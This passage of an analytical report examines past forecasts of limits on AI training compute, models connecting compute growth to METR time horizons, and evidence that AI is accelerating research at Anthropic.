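| Carey | Early 2022 | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ (PaLM, 2022) | 450 times too high |
| Lohn and Musser | End of 2025 | 1.5 × 10³⁰ | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4, 2025) | 3,000 times too high |
| Epoch AI's projection | 2025 | 8 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4, 2025) | 6 times too low |

Epoch AI's projection was too low partly because growth in its simulations starts to slow in 2022. In the case with the earliest return to Moore's law, the slowdown reduces the 2025 figure by a little over a quarter. The assumed growth rate made a larger difference. Doubling every six months means growing 4× a year, but the compute used in the largest known training run grew about 5× a year between PaLM and Grok 4. The forecast of when the fast trend will end is still unresolved, because Epoch AI's earliest date for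 it is around 2030.

An essay in a 2022 contest on the forecasting site Metaculus based its limit on the world's computing capacity rather than on a budget. It estimated that capacity by dividing three years of hardware spending, about $3 trillion, by the price per unit of computing speed. It then calculated how many days the largest training run would take if it used all the world's computing. If runs grow faster than total capacity, that number rises until the runs are too large to carry out. The essay predicted that the largest run would take one full day by 2026, but its starting figure for the largest run was 17 petaflop/s-days, less than 1/200 of the computing used to train GPT-3.

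The measure is still useful with better numbers. At full rated speed, the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 could have performed all the operations in Grok 4's training in 4.4 hours. Adding every phone, PC, games console and server would have cut the time to between 50 minutes and 3.5 hours.

### The 2024 study that found room until 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training runs could keep growing 4× a year through 2030, given the limits set by electricity, chips, data and the delays inside very large training systems. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training used, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) reached the same conclusion, and listed investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons that growth might depart from the trend.

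The conclusion depends on how many chips one developer can put into one run. Epoch AI assumed that a single company would have 10% to 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips and use about 80% of its chips for training. Its central estimate was that the largest run could use 26% of the world's total. The table compares the main assumptions with the evidence from 2025 and 2026.

| Assumption in 2024 | Evidence by late 2026 |
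|---|---|
| One company has 10–40% of AI chips | At the end of 2025, Google owned about 25%, but OpenAI, the largest user among frontier developers, used only 11% |
| 80% of a company's chips go to training | OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and serving users in 2025 |
| AI chip production grows 30–100% a year, and each chip gets 44% faster | New computing power has grown about 2.5× a year, within the implied range of 1.9× to 2.9× |
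| About 20% of leading-edge wafers go to AI chips | About 10% in 2025, and roughly a third in 2026 |
| Leading-edge wafer output grows 5–20% a year | TSMC expects revenue to grow 44% in 2026, partly through higher prices |
| Power is the tightest limit, followed by chips | Chips are the tightest limit, especially their memory |

The forecast of chip production has held up well, but Epoch AI underestimated how many wafers AI would take and overestimated how much computing one developer could use for a single run.

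The 10–40% range came from chip ownership at the start of 2024, when Google owned an estimated 0.4 to 1.4 million H100e out of a world total of 1.5 to 3.5 million. According to Epoch AI, the five largest cloud companies owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But these companies rent much of it to others, so the share available to any one AI developer is much smaller.

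The 80% came from assuming that a developer spends equal amounts on training and serving users in one year, then quadruples its spending on training while its spending on users stays the same. This leaves out growth in user requests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for model output appears to be growing much faster than supply, which makes it costly for a developer to reserve most of its chips for one training run.

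If the largest developer has 11% of the world's AI compute and uses half of its share for one run, the run gets 5.5% of the total instead of 26%. Epoch AI calculated that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need almost 20 million H100e. For that to be 5.5% of the world's stock, the stock would have to be about 360 million. Under the same assumptions as the earlier projections of AI compute, the stock would pass that level by the end of 2030 if spending on chips grew about 20% a year from 2027, but would reach only 229 million if spending stayed flat.

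A run of this size by 2030 is therefore still plausible. Grok 4 was nearly three times as large as the 2024 trend implied for mid-2025, so the largest run needs to grow only about 3× a year from there to reach 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030. However, little public information exists about the largest runs. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, and it is hard to tell whether growth has slowed or developers have kept larger runs private.

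### Why the dates were wrong

A predicted ceiling deserves a lot of weight as an upper bound on how long a growth rate can last. No run since 2018 has exceeded the spending limits Carey proposed for a single experiment. The predicted dates for reaching a ceiling deserve much less weight, because a trend can end before it reaches its ceiling, as OpenAI's did, or slow down and reach it years later.

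The most important error in the early dates was the assumed growth rate. If Carey had used a doubling time of 6 months instead of the 3.5 months that OpenAI first published, and changed nothing else, his private limit would have fallen between late 2024 and late 2027, and his government limit between 2026 and 2030. A difference of 2.5 months in the doubling time therefore moves the private limit by roughly three to five years. Later forecasters erred in the other direction, since the largest training runs grew faster than a six-month doubling time implied.

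Forecasters also underestimated how much companies would spend. Carey's private limit was $20 billion, but Epoch AI puts the capital cost of one campus that Amazon built for Anthropic at about $35 billion. A training run costs much less than that because it uses the campus for only part of its working life, but companies have shown that they will commit more than Carey's limit to a single site. AI capital expenditure as a whole is now close to $1 trillion a year, the figure OpenAI gave in 2018 for the world's entire hardware budget.

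Even spending ten times as much would postpone the limit by little more than a year on OpenAI's trend, or by two to three years with a six-month doubling time.

Companies cannot easily repeat such an increase, because ten times today's AI spending would be almost a tenth of world GDP. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. It appears to have been right, since the first four spent about $26 billion more than their operations brought in. Epoch AI was forecasting only a few months ahead from companies' published accounts, whereas Carey had to guess how much a company might be willing to spend several years later.

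The third reason is that AI started with a tiny share of the world's computing. In 2018, the hardware for the largest training run cost less than a hundred-thousandth of what the world spent on hardware each year. Even in 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that chip makers could raise AI chip production 100-fold by taking capacity from other products. Developers could therefore enlarge their runs for years without waiting for new chip factories. A forecaster could also misjudge the world's total by a factor of ten without changing the conclusion much.

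An error in the estimated ceiling matters far more for today's trend, because the shares are already large. The five leading developers used 38% of AI compute at the end of 2025, and the four largest designers of AI chips bought about 90% of high-bandwidth memory. If the five developers' computing keeps growing 4× a year and the total 3×, their share would reach a ceiling of 50% in about one year, compared with 3.3 years for a ceiling of 100%.

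The largest single training run can still grow, but only by taking computing power from the developer's experiments and paying users. In 2018 a developer could buy more chips instead, with little effect on the rest of the world.

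## What a halt in the share's rise would do to forecasts of AI progress

Many forecasts of AI progress assume that the leading developers' computing power will keep growing faster than the world's. One of the best known is AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI surpasses human researchers before the end of 2027. Its supplement on compute gives separate growth rates for the world's AI compute and for the leader's share of it, so one can calculate how much of the forecast depends on the share.

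### The share's part in AI 2027

In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected the world's AI compute to grow 2.25× a year through 2027 and the leading company's share of it to grow 1.5× a year, so the company's compute would grow about 3.4× a year. Measured in logarithms, the rising share supplies a third of that growth, because 2.25 is 1.5 × 1.5 and the share adds a third factor of 1.5.

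At 3.4× a year, the leader's computing power grows about 39-fold in three years. With a constant share of the world's AI compute, it would have grown only 11-fold and reached the level forecast for December 2027 in mid-2029, a year and a half late. The scenario's training runs would also have been smaller. The run from April 2026 to March 2027 uses 2 × 10²⁸ operations because the company has 14% of the world's AI compute by then. With the 6% it had during its first run, it could have performed fewer than 9 × 10²⁷.

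The next table compares the forecast with growth in 2025, using Epoch AI's estimates for the world and for OpenAI, the largest user among frontier developers.

| | AI 2027's forecast (per year) | Estimate for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| World's AI compute | 2.25× | 3× |
| Leading company's share | 1.5× | 1.5× |
| Leading company's computing power | 3.4× | 4.5× |
| Part of the company's growth that came from the share | 33% | 27% |

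Dean's forecast was accurate for the share but too low for the world's computing power. But if OpenAI's computing power grew only 3.2×, as its spending suggests, the rise in the share accounted for about 6% of the growth. The evidence for 2025 is therefore consistent with the rising share contributing a lot or almost nothing.

Dean expected growth in the world's AI computing power to slow after 2027 as chip production ran into the limits of wafer supply. The silicon area of AI chips made each year would then grow about 1.25× a year instead of 1.65×. If chips still improved 1.35× a year, new computing power would grow 1.7× a year. The computing power of a leader whose share had stopped rising would eventually grow at the same rate, which is less than half the leader's previous rate on a log scale. In AI 2027 this slowdown comes too late to matter, because superintelligent AI arrives in the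 last quarter of 2027. Someone who expects the same events five years later would also need to lower the growth rates, because computing power would probably be growing more slowly by then.

### From computing power to time horizons

Forecasting AI progress from computing power requires a measure of progress and a rule that connects the two. A common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the time horizon for software tasks at 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

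Computing power also grew at a steady rate in those years. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of how the two trends are connected. It has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the number of operations used in training, E is the number used in experiments, and A is the quality of the algorithms. F is whatever rule turns effective compute into a time horizon. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much additional experiments help.

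If developers stopped increasing their experiments, A would keep rising for a while, but each improvement would make the next one harder, and progress would slow towards zero. Algorithms can improve at a steady rate only if experimental compute keeps growing. In the long run, the second equation gives:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

When growth in compute slows, algorithmic progress slows gradually. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that, at recent growth rates, algorithmic progress takes months to get halfway to its new pace, and somewhat longer once compute is growing slowly.

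The last step assumes that training and experiments each keep a constant part of research compute, which excludes the computing used to serve customers. The equations then combine into:

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Growth rates are measured on a logarithmic scale, so 2× a year is half as fast as 4× a year. Since horizons and compute both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that γ was constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

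Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and take 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI. With the same algorithms, ten times as much training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. Ten times as much compute for both training and experiments eventually makes it 7.7 times as long. If research compute grows 4× a year, these values give a doubling time of 6.8 months, close to the seven months that METR measured.

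### The test on Llama and Qwen

The model predicts that, among systems built with the same algorithms, the logarithm of the time horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer trained models of several sizes by nearly the same methods, so the models in a family differ mainly in training compute.

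For most of the data, the researchers estimated time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. For Llama, they also measured the horizon directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They fitted a single slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. Training compute explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after accounting for those levels.

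The largest models did somewhat worse than the line predicts. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, so the largest version had too little data for its size. When the researchers replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have achieved the same training loss, the fit improved to 94.9%. A curve that flattens at the top fits even better, at 97.2%.

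The result supports a steady relationship between training compute and horizon across about four orders of magnitude, but it comes from only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider it decisive. It also tests only the first equation. The algorithms within each family are the same, so the data cannot show whether algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute. In the model, that dependence accounts for nearly half the effect of a slowdown.

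### A delay of four to seven years

For their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They extended the series to 2030 using OpenAI's spending projections, which the press reported in September 2025. In this projection, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

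An AI system would then complete one-month tasks with 50% success in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. The delay is longer for harder milestones because AI reaches the easier ones while compute is still growing quickly. With the flattening curve, the delays are longer still. For one-week tasks at 50% success, the delay is seven years instead of two.

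OpenAI's projections from 2025 are out of date because the company has since raised its plans. Larger plans can delay the forecast slowdown but don't remove it, since something like the limits on total output and company budgets will still apply later. If horizons double every four months, each extra year of fast growth makes them eight times as long before the slowdown begins.

### How much slower growth would cost

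The table shows how slower growth in research compute would affect the time horizon, starting from an assumed case in which the horizon doubles every four months while compute grows 4× a year. The second column follows Whitfill and colleagues' rule that the horizon's growth slows in proportion to compute growth. The third assumes that algorithms keep improving 3.5× a year however slowly compute grows. The last column gives the rate of algorithmic progress needed to keep the doubling time at four months.

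| Growth of research compute | Doubling time if algorithms slow too | Doubling time if algorithms keep improving 3.5× a year | Algorithmic progress needed for a four-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× a year | 4 months | 4 months | 3.5× a year |
| 3× a year | 5 months | 4.5 months | 4.7× a year |
| 2.2× a year | 7 months | 5.2 months | 6.4× a year |
| 2× a year | 8 months | 5.4 months | 7× a year |
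| 1.4× a year | 16 months | 6.6 months | 10× a year |
| 1.3× a year | 21 months | 7 months | 11× a year |

The 2.2× row corresponds to the recent trend in spending on AI chips, and the last two rows to flat spending.

For example, going from tasks of two working days (16 hours) to tasks of one working month (167 hours) takes 3.4 doublings, or 14 months at one doubling every four months. If compute grows 2.2× a year and algorithmic progress slows with it, the same progress takes two years. If compute grows 1.3× a year, it takes six years if algorithmic progress also slows and two years if it doesn't. A moderate slowdown therefore causes a fairly small delay on either assumption, and forecasters disagree mainly about the effects of a severe one.

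The 3.5× figure is Whitfill and colleagues' own estimate of past algorithmic progress. They used γ to calculate how much effective compute the growth in time horizons required, then subtracted the growth in training compute. The 95% interval runs from about 2× to 37× a year, so past data are a weak guide to how much algorithms could offset slower growth in compute.

### Why horizons sped up after 2024

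Time horizons have recently grown faster than the old trend, in which they doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 analysis of METR's updated data, puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3× on the old trend. With Whitfill and colleagues' values for γ and λ/β, a doubling time of four months would require research compute to grow roughly tenfold a year. No estimate of that growth at OpenAI or Anthropic is so high, so the fitted model leaves out something important.

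The same analysis links the recent speed-up in AI progress to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Developers used little computing power for it at first, then quickly increased the amount. The analysis forecasts a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning will make up a sizeable part of their spending. If this is right, the speed-up also came from a rising share, in this case of each developer's own computing, and it will end even if developers keep adding chips.

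The choice of which past trend to extrapolate changes forecasts about as much as a moderate slowdown does. According to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, AI systems will complete one-month software tasks by the end of 2027 if the recent pace continues, and by the end of 2029 if progress follows the long-run trend. The essay expects the recent pace to be the better guide, but cautions against extending either trend much past one-month tasks, because AI may by then be speeding up AI research.

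### Whether AI research can make up the difference

Whitfill and colleagues' main model leaves out research labour, both human and AI. It therefore rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. In an appendix, they add human researchers and find that halving the growth of compute would reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That estimate assumes that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6× a year, but AI assistance could make effective research labour grow much faster.

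The appendix's equation also gives the labour growth needed to offset a slowdown. If compute growth fell from 4× to 3× a year, effective research labour would have to grow 2.9× a year to keep horizons on their previous path. If compute growth fell to 2.2×, labour would have to grow 5.5× a year, and at 1.3×, about 16×. If AI doubled every researcher's productivity and then stopped improving, progress would speed up for a while and then slow again as ideas became harder to find.

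The best evidence that AI is speeding up research comes from a METR investigation at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, including results from unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a 1.9-fold increase on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

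An index of this type gives each AI system a single capability score and each benchmark a difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out a version in which a system scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The 1.9-fold increase is in points gained per year. It depends on the assumption that one number can represent capability, and METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

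METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. If progress really is 1.9 times as fast, that gain would roughly offset a drop in compute growth from 4× to 2.2× a year. Under the proportional rule, such a drop would multiply the pace of progress by 0.57, leaving it at 1.08 times the old rate. At the ends of METR's range, the pace would be 0.7 or 1.7 times the old rate.

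However, the acceleration happened while Anthropic's compute spending was growing about 4× a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. METR's finding means that compute did not have to grow faster for progress to accelerate, but no developer has yet tested whether progress would stay fast if compute grew more slowly. METR saw no major bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms for the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion because its view changed several times during the investigation.

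Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR found most useful. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also mentions disagreements within METR's team. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it "hard to say exactly how much" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

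Other estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Anthropic's employees reported in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Anthropic also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) used that figure to calculate that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before, though some of his colleagues disagree.

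At the low end, *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering work 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only about 1.15 times as fast. Writing code is only part of research, and faster programmers still have to wait for experiments to finish. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the GATE model, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. If METR is right, progress has far exceeded that expectation.

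AI research labour can grow quickly even when compute doesn't, because models of a given ability keep getting cheaper to run. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9× and 900× a year, depending on the level. A fixed number of chips could therefore run more than 5.5 times as many AI workers of the same ability each year, enough to meet the requirement for compute growth of 2.2×. But useful research would not necessarily grow in proportion to the number of workers. The hardest problems may need the newest and most expensive models, and the additional workers would compete for the same experimental compute. The appendix's equation allows labour to replace experiments quite easily, so it overstates how much AI workers can offset if researchers need a certain number of large experiments to test their ideas.

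AI research also uses a growing amount of compute. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Suppose, for illustration, that agents used 1% of a company's compute and that their prices reflected the computing they needed. If the company's compute grew 4× a year and agent use kept doubling monthly, agents would need all of it within about eight months. Part of the recent acceleration may therefore come from a rise in agents' share of compute, which also can't continue at its present rate.

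### Training, experiments and customers

When growth in a developer's total compute slows, its research doesn't have to slow at the same time, because the developer can move chips to research from other uses. Suppose a company splits its compute evenly between research and customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, and growth in its total compute slows from 4× to 2.2× a year. It could keep research compute growing 4× a year by giving research a growing fraction of the total. That fraction would reach 91% after one year and 100% about two months later, leaving no compute for the customers whose payments help cover the cost.

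Moving chips from research to serving customers would make a slowdown worse. If the company's total compute grows 2.2× in a year and the share serving customers rises from 50% to 60%, research compute grows only 1.8×. Under the proportional rule, the horizon's doubling time would then be nearly ten months instead of seven. Such a shift is plausible because demand for model output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

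Developers can also move compute between experiments and the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, found this to be true of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, as well as OpenAI. It compared the research spending that the two Chinese companies disclosed before going public with the estimated cost of training the models they released. Companies that follow the leaders might need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on training. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to show whether it holds generally.

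Under Whitfill and colleagues' equations, a developer that raised the final training run's share of research compute from 10% to 50% would make that run five times as large and the time horizon at first 2.1 times as long. But compute for experiments would fall by 44%, and algorithms would gradually fall behind where they would otherwise have been. In the long run, the horizon would be only 1.6 times as long as without the change. Record training runs could therefore keep getting larger for a year or two while the research behind later models slowed.

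AI 2027 relies heavily on this kind of reallocation. In Dean's forecast, the leading company's experiments use 6% of its compute in 2026 and 35% in the last quarter of 2027, while the share used to serve customers falls from 28% to 13%. Experimental compute grows 22-fold between the two periods because the company's total compute grows 3.8-fold and the share used for experiments grows 5.8-fold. Dean calls these allocations a best guess, and they already differ from OpenAI's in 2025, when serving customers took about half its compute rather than the 30% in Dean's table.

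Futurum Group (2026), a consultancy, projects the opposite shift for the industry, with inference rising from 58.6% of spending on infrastructure for AI platforms in 2025 to 71.7% in 2030 and training falling from 41.4% to 28.3%. If a developer's total compute grew 2.2× a year and its split between training and inference followed the same path, its training compute would grow about 2.0× a year, a small additional slowdown. The projection is weak evidence for frontier developers because it covers a market of about $39 billion in 2025, far less than the largest technology companies spent on AI.

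Changes in hardware also favour inference, because capacity for running AI agents is growing faster than capacity in 8-bit operations. Developers may therefore be able to serve more customers, or run more AI researchers, using fewer chips than the growth in 8-bit operations would suggest. Training runs that depend mainly on raw speed would benefit less.

Outsiders would find it hard to notice any of these shifts. Epoch AI counts research and customer use together in its estimates of each developer's compute, so the frontier share could keep rising while research compute stagnated. Globaia reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between improving capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped that part before METR reached a conclusion.
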